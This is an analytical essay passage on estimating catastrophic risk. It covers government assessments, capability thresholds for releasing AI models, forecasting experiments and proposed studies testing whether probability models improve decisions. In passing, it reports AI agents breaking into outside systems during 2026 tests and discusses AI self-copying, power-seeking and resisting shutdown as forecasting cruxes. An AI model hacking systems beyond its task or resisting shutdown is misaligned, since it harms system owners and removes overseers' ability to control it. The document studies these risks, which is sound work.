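In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring DHS and FEMA to assess global catastrophic risk. The resulting study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, from the RAND-run Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, summarises it. The study's 19 authors included Nidhi Kalra and Robert Lempert, who had both recommended ways to make decisions without agreeing on probabilities.

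RAND's main finding was that overall risk had increased in recent years and would probably increase further over the next decade, though not from supervolcanoes or from asteroids and comets.

Judging whether a risk is rising requires less accuracy than estimating its probability. Someone can be confident that a risk has doubled without knowing whether it has gone from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 5% to 10%. But if the risk from one threat falls while the risk from another rises, an analyst has to know which change is larger to say whether the overall risk is rising. This is easy when one of the threats is asteroids, because their risk is so small that even eliminating it would hardly affect the total. It would be much harder if the danger of nuclear war were falling while the danger from AI was rising.

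A government also can't work out how much to spend from the direction of a risk alone. In the earlier example of a $50 billion policy with a threshold of 1%, the policy would still be too expensive if the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a rise from 5% to 10% would only add to the support for a policy that was already justified. A finding that risk is rising is most useful as a reason to reconsider a decision that was close to the threshold.

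### From risk limits to tests of AI models

Governments considering AI policy need to know how large the risk is and what their measures would achieve. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which legal and policy measures were most promising for reducing the probability of an AI catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Such a study addresses how much of the risk a policy would remove, which surveys of the probability of extinction leave out. The answers are still judgements, and agreement among the experts doesn't make them accurate.

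AI companies must decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way for untested probabilities to inform that decision. They distinguish between risk thresholds, which limit how likely a certain amount of harm may be, and capability thresholds, which are abilities that make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not yet let risk estimates decide individual cases, because the estimates are not reliable enough.

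For example, a company might decide that none of its models may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a model would reach this limit if it helped beginners complete half the tasks in a laboratory test. The company therefore requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on the test. When a new model scores 30%, nobody has to estimate the probability of an epidemic again. Other researchers can repeat the test, and managers who want an early release can't get one by arguing for a lower probability.

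The estimate still matters. If the analysts made the added risk ten times too low, a model scoring just under 50% would add almost a full percentage point of risk, even if the company ran every test correctly. The company would still have relied on an untested probability when it set the threshold, which affects every later release. Outsiders can examine the threshold before anyone knows which products it will delay, but only if the company publishes the estimate behind it. DHS did not publish its total for bioterrorism.

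The committee's objection about terrorists also applies to capability thresholds. If a company blocks help with one step of making a weapon, attackers may look for help with another step or use another company's model. A threshold based on how attackers behave today could therefore prevent less harm than the analysts expected, as with the vaccine against agent A.

### Comparisons and totals

Reviewers have often trusted comparisons between risks more than absolute estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this view of reactor accidents in 1979, and the National Academies took a similar view of nuclear war in 2023. In the bioterrorism review, however, the National Research Council told DHS, which had published only comparisons, to publish absolute estimates as well. The council's committee also had good reason to distrust the comparisons, because attackers can switch to whichever weapon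 the government has neglected. A ranking of reactor faults doesn't have this problem, because repairing a valve doesn't make a pump more likely to fail.

The agencies have left little evidence that the numbers changed their decisions. The clearest exceptions are the two response plans that drew directly on DHS's assessments. According to GAO, the planners used the assessments because they considered them more accurate than the department's earlier planning assumptions. No large biological attack had tested either set of estimates, but the planners could at least see how DHS had arrived at the newer one.

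## What evidence would show whether the numbers and models help

Government records rarely show whether probability estimates improve decisions, because nobody knows what officials would have chosen without them. Experiments can make that comparison. But the idea that estimates help combines five claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. Numbers convey more information than words.
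2. People who read numbers don't trust them too much.
3. People judge a probability more accurately if they split the question into parts.
4. People change their minds as they expected to when a crux resolves.
5. People make better decisions with a model than without one.

Most of the experiments described here concern ordinary questions with known answers, so it also matters how far their results apply to a catastrophe that has never happened.

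### What words lose

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this case and then measures how much information such phrases lose.

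They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence agency. One of the 380 questions was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The forecasters had all answered in numbers. The researchers rounded each number to the middle of the range that a phrase would cover, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. If only two phrases cover the whole scale, a forecast of 2% becomes 25%. If 2% was right, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.02 to 0.07.

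| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Loss with seven official phrases | Loss with seven equal ranges | Loss with three ranges | Loss with two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

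Most forecasters lost very little accuracy with the official phrases, which the US Director of National Intelligence recommends to analysts. They lost much more with two ranges, which correspond to expressions like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. A few questions also pull up their average, and their median loss with two ranges was 142%.

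In practice words probably lose more than this, because the calculation assumes that the reader knows exactly which range each phrase covers. Kennedy didn't.

The results are less clear for small probabilities. According to US Holocaust Memorial Museum staff, Friedman commented that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. This was true of superforecasters, whose average Brier score became 86% worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts of 0–14% to the middle of that range. For all forecasters together, the average became only 3.4% worse and the median slightly improved. Under the logarithmic rule, rounding improved both the average and the median. Many ordinary forecasters had evidently given probabilities too close to zero, so replacing their numbers with "remote" did little or no harm.

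Both 2022 medians for extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, lie in this lowest range, so rounding would erase the disagreement, but the study doesn't show that the disagreement contains information. The average superforecaster could reliably divide the scale into about 11 steps, each nine percentage points wide if the steps are equal. Friedman and colleagues also had to change every forecast of 0% to 1% for the logarithmic rule, so the test using that rule provides little evidence about probabilities below 1%.

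The tournament's forecasters did well on events that could happen only once, though some people think nobody can give a probability to a unique event. This result supports a reply that Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention, that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one chooses the reference class. But the forecasters had two advantages that forecasters of extinction from AI lack, since they made the average forecast only 76 days before the question closed and could learn from the results of earlier questions.

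### Reading numbers and giving them

Critics of numerical estimates often worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Some participants read, for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be in a particular compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported acting.

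| Participants | Change in support when the brief used numbers |
|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.10, which could easily be chance |
| 199 officials at Air University | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | −0.45 |

Support didn't rise in any group, whereas it should have risen if numbers had created an illusion of rigour. The officials at Air University also became more willing to wait for further information, with an average rating of 4.11 instead of 3.14.

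However, the Air University officials considered only one version of the hostage rescue. In that version, numbers reduced support among the War College officials by a similar amount, 0.92. But the numbers made almost no difference to the War College officials' overall support for the drone strike or the aid. So the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from one case. It also doesn't show that the caution was wise, because these fictional decisions had no right answer.

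Both versions of the hostage brief also warned readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and their information incomplete. Someone who reads in a headline that experts put the chance of extinction at 3% gets no such warning. Most of the probabilities in the hostage case were between 35% and 80%, and people may respond differently to very small ones. Nobody in the experiment read the results of a complicated model, so Pindyck could still be right that such models make guesses look scientific, even if people read a single percentage sensibly.

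In a second experiment, participants gave their own probabilities for 30 factual questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and for five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either numbers or a set of seven phrases. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the online participants' scores were 11% worse. People using numbers chose more extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified.

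The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the 2018 study. To compare numbers with phrases fairly, Friedman and colleagues replaced every numerical answer with the average value for the corresponding phrase. This removed any benefit from fine distinctions but kept the harm from overconfidence. The worst forecasters also caused most of the difference. Without the bottom quarter of forecasters, the officials' gap fell to 5%, and among the better half there was no clear gap.

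The studies suggest that practised forecasters' numbers contain information that words would lose, while unpractised people tend to give estimates too close to 0% or 100%. A government can offer training. In the 2018 data, people with an hour of training in probability could make slightly finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. But nobody can practise on extinctions, so it is uncertain whether AI forecasters resemble the practised group or the unpractised one.

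### Splitting a question into parts

Someone who directly guesses how much milk a country drinks in a year could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. She will probably do better if she multiplies the population by a guess at how much one person drinks.

Experiments support this approach for some problems. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly gave 151 people either a problem or the same problem split into parts. Those given the parts made better judgements, especially about subjects they knew little about. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In their new experiments with 280 people and ten problems, splitting again helped with extreme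 and uncertain values.

These results seem to favour Carlsmith's method in one respect, because the probability of extinction from AI may be both extreme and uncertain. But decomposition improves the milk estimate because the population is well known. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes the method as splitting a problem into parts that are easier to estimate. The chance that people would regain control after an AI disaster isn't obviously easier to estimate than the chance of extinction itself.

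The same work warns that multiplying components is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If someone typically misjudges each of six steps by a factor of 1.5, the typical error in the product depends on how the errors are related.

| Errors in the six steps | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| Independent | A factor of 2.7 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | A factor of 6.4 |
| The same in every step | A factor of 11.4 |

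If her direct guess at the total is typically wrong by a factor of five, splitting the question improves her estimate in the first case and worsens it in the other two. The first case is the least realistic, because an optimist about AI may well underestimate every step. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a more general formula for random error in decomposed probabilities, which analysts could use to compare them with direct estimates.

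Two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested splitting on probabilities instead of quantities. Business students answered 32 general knowledge questions directly and also with the help of a related event. If A is the answer in question and B is the related event, the second method uses the formula

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

The students' answers were more accurate with this method, and more consistent when they retook the questionnaire. This result is better evidence for models of AI risk than the milk example, because it concerns probabilities. A crux has the same structure, with B as the crux and A as the catastrophe.

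The formula averages two conditional probabilities, so the result always lies between them. Carlsmith's chain instead multiplies its steps, so each error carries through to the total. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on an effective altruism forum, cites several writers who argue that multiplication reliably makes events look less likely than they are. The experiments therefore give some support to using conditional questions, but they don't show that people judge extinction more accurately by multiplying six probabilities.

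### Whether cruxes change minds

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they would change their estimates if real demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour confirmed the theory. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. The sceptics' response could show whether people change their minds about AI when they said they would.

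The break-ins alone wouldn't settle the institute's questions. The METR crux was about abilities such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown, which are different from breaking into a computer. McCaslin and colleagues' question about power-seeking does count hacking and infiltrating important systems, but it also requires that developers have to try to disable or destroy the AI, at a cost of more than $5 million. Their question about AI systems depriving people of rights sets a much higher bar, which AI systems could meet, for example, by freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

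Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from then on whether forecasters update as they had expected to. An interviewer could ask the 2023 participants about the break-ins before then. Each sceptic would give a current estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, and then say whether the break-ins were the kind of demonstration they had meant.

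If a sceptic says yes and has raised their estimate, they have done what the sceptics said they would do. If they say yes but haven't raised it, that is evidence against using cruxes, unless some other news has reassured them. A no is harder to interpret. The sceptic may be making excuses, or may be drawing a fair distinction, since an agent that follows an instruction to hack and strays outside the test is arguably different from one that seeks power for itself. The 2023 questions didn't describe these events, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

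Several events may also happen together. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it didn't ask how the cruxes were related. Suppose a sceptic would go from 1% to 3% after either of two alarming findings. After learning of both, the sceptic might still say 3% if the findings reflect the same ability, but might reasonably say 9% if they are unrelated. If the sceptic says 3% in a follow-up, it would be unclear whether they ignored the second finding or had already allowed for it.

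### An experiment with officials

Even if estimates change people's beliefs, they may not improve people's decisions. *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models* tested whether a model built from judgements improves business decisions. In a laboratory, 96 people allocated marketing resources in problems of different sizes, with different amounts of random noise in the market. The model generally improved their decisions, particularly as measured by profit. This shows that such models can help, at least when a decision has a measurable result.

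An experiment on catastrophic risk could use simulated cases. Researchers might invent a country that faces a possible epidemic, then set the true probability of each way it could start and the true effect of each policy. They would randomly give each official one of three briefs:

- A point estimate of the total risk, such as 3%.
- A decomposed model with a probability for each route.
- A description of the same routes in words, without numbers.

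The officials would choose a policy, and the researchers would score it by its expected loss, calculated from the true probabilities. Scoring it by whether the simulated epidemic happens would sometimes penalize a good decision for bad luck. The third brief has to describe the same routes as the second. Otherwise the model might appear to help only because readers of the third brief received more information.

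Some briefs need to contain wrong numbers, because the dispute is about numbers that may be wrong. The researchers could give some briefs accurate estimates, others estimates that are all ten times too high, and the rest estimates that are wrong for only one route. They could also vary whether the brief warns that its estimates are untested.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The model leads to better choices than words even when every probability is ten times too high | The claim that models help even if the total is wrong |
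| Officials with wrong numbers choose worse than officials with words | Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that poorly supported numbers mislead policymakers |
| The model helps unless one route is wrong | Using models only where someone has checked how the routes compare |
| The description in words works as well as the model | Drawing the diagram but leaving out the probabilities |

The study would not have to be very large. Suppose officials choose the better policy 50% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in the other. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 390 independent choices per group. If each official judged ten cases, and each official's choices were only weakly correlated with one another (0.1), the study would need about 75 officials per group, or 150 in total, compared with the 407 recruited for the 2017 study.

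The researchers would have chosen the errors themselves, so the experiment couldn't show how often real estimates of AI risk are wrong in each way. That frequency determines whether the estimates help on balance. The experiment also couldn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's moral premise about justifying restrictions, which would still need an answer even if officials made much better decisions with numbers.

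### Rankings from independent teams

A second study could partly test whether models rank interventions more reliably than they estimate the total. Several teams would receive the same list of ten measures against AI catastrophe, with the same budget for each. Each team would first rank the measures by judgement, then build its own model and rank them again. The teams would have no contact until all had finished.

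Ten measures make 45 pairs, and two random rankings would put about half of those pairs in the same order. Suppose the teams' estimates of the total risk range from 0.1% to 10%, but any two teams agree on the order of about 40 pairs after modelling. This would support the defenders of decomposed models, because the rankings would vary far less between teams than the totals do. If two teams typically agreed on only 25 pairs, a government would have no good reason to follow any one team's ranking.

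Comparing the teams' first rankings with their later ones would show what the models had added. If the teams agreed on 25 pairs at first and 40 after building models, the models would have brought them closer. If the teams had already agreed on 40 pairs at first, the models would have made little difference to agreement, although they might still have helped the teams explain their choices.

Disagreement between teams would be stronger evidence than agreement. If two teams rank the same two measures in opposite orders, at least one team must be wrong, but teams that agree may have relied on the same published estimates or made the same mistake about how governments behave. The organisers could reduce this problem by recruiting teams from different fields and asking half the teams to design their own steps without seeing Carlsmith's.

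They could also give every team a simulated power station whose true ranking only the organisers know. If the teams that agreed with one another were also usually right, agreement would deserve some weight in similar problems. But this wouldn't show that it deserves the same weight for AI, where the teams can't consult data on how often the parts fail.

### Updates registered before 2030

A third study would ask people, before the 2030 questions resolve, how they expect the answers to change their minds. Each participant would give a probability of catastrophe, a probability for each crux, and the probability of catastrophe they would hold after each possible answer. They would also give estimates for important combinations of answers, because the cruxes may be related. When a question resolves, the researchers would ask each participant for a new estimate without first showing them their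 old ones.

In the earlier example about an AI resisting shutdown, the worried person started at 20% and expected to fall to 4% if no AI had resisted by 2030. Suppose none does and the person then says 18%. They have moved two percentage points instead of 16, an eighth of the registered change. The researchers could calculate this fraction for every participant and every question. If it were usually close to one on both sides, that would be good evidence that people can use cruxes to identify what evidence to look for. A fraction close to zero would mean that people discussing cruxes were mostly describing how they would like to reason.

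Registration also makes participants say in advance whether an event would raise or lower their estimates. Without that record, a participant could interpret a serious accident either as evidence of danger or as something that would prompt government action, whichever supported what they already believed.

Other events will change people's estimates before 2030, as the release of GPT-4 did during the 2023 collaboration, so researchers could ask for new estimates every few months and look for a change soon after each answer becomes known. They should also ask a second group that never registered expectations, in case registering an update makes people more likely to carry it out.

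The study should measure how much each person's answers change, as well as the gap between the groups. Learning the answer to the best 2023 crux is expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. With 22 participants, a change that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in their answers. The expected changes for individuals were often larger.

Even if everyone updated as they had registered, they could all be moving towards the wrong number. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust a group's estimates for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right. The 2022 tournament doesn't help answer this yet, since the institute found no link between short-range accuracy and worry about existential risk. The questions that resolve in 2030 will test forecasts over about eight years, a small part of the period to 2100.
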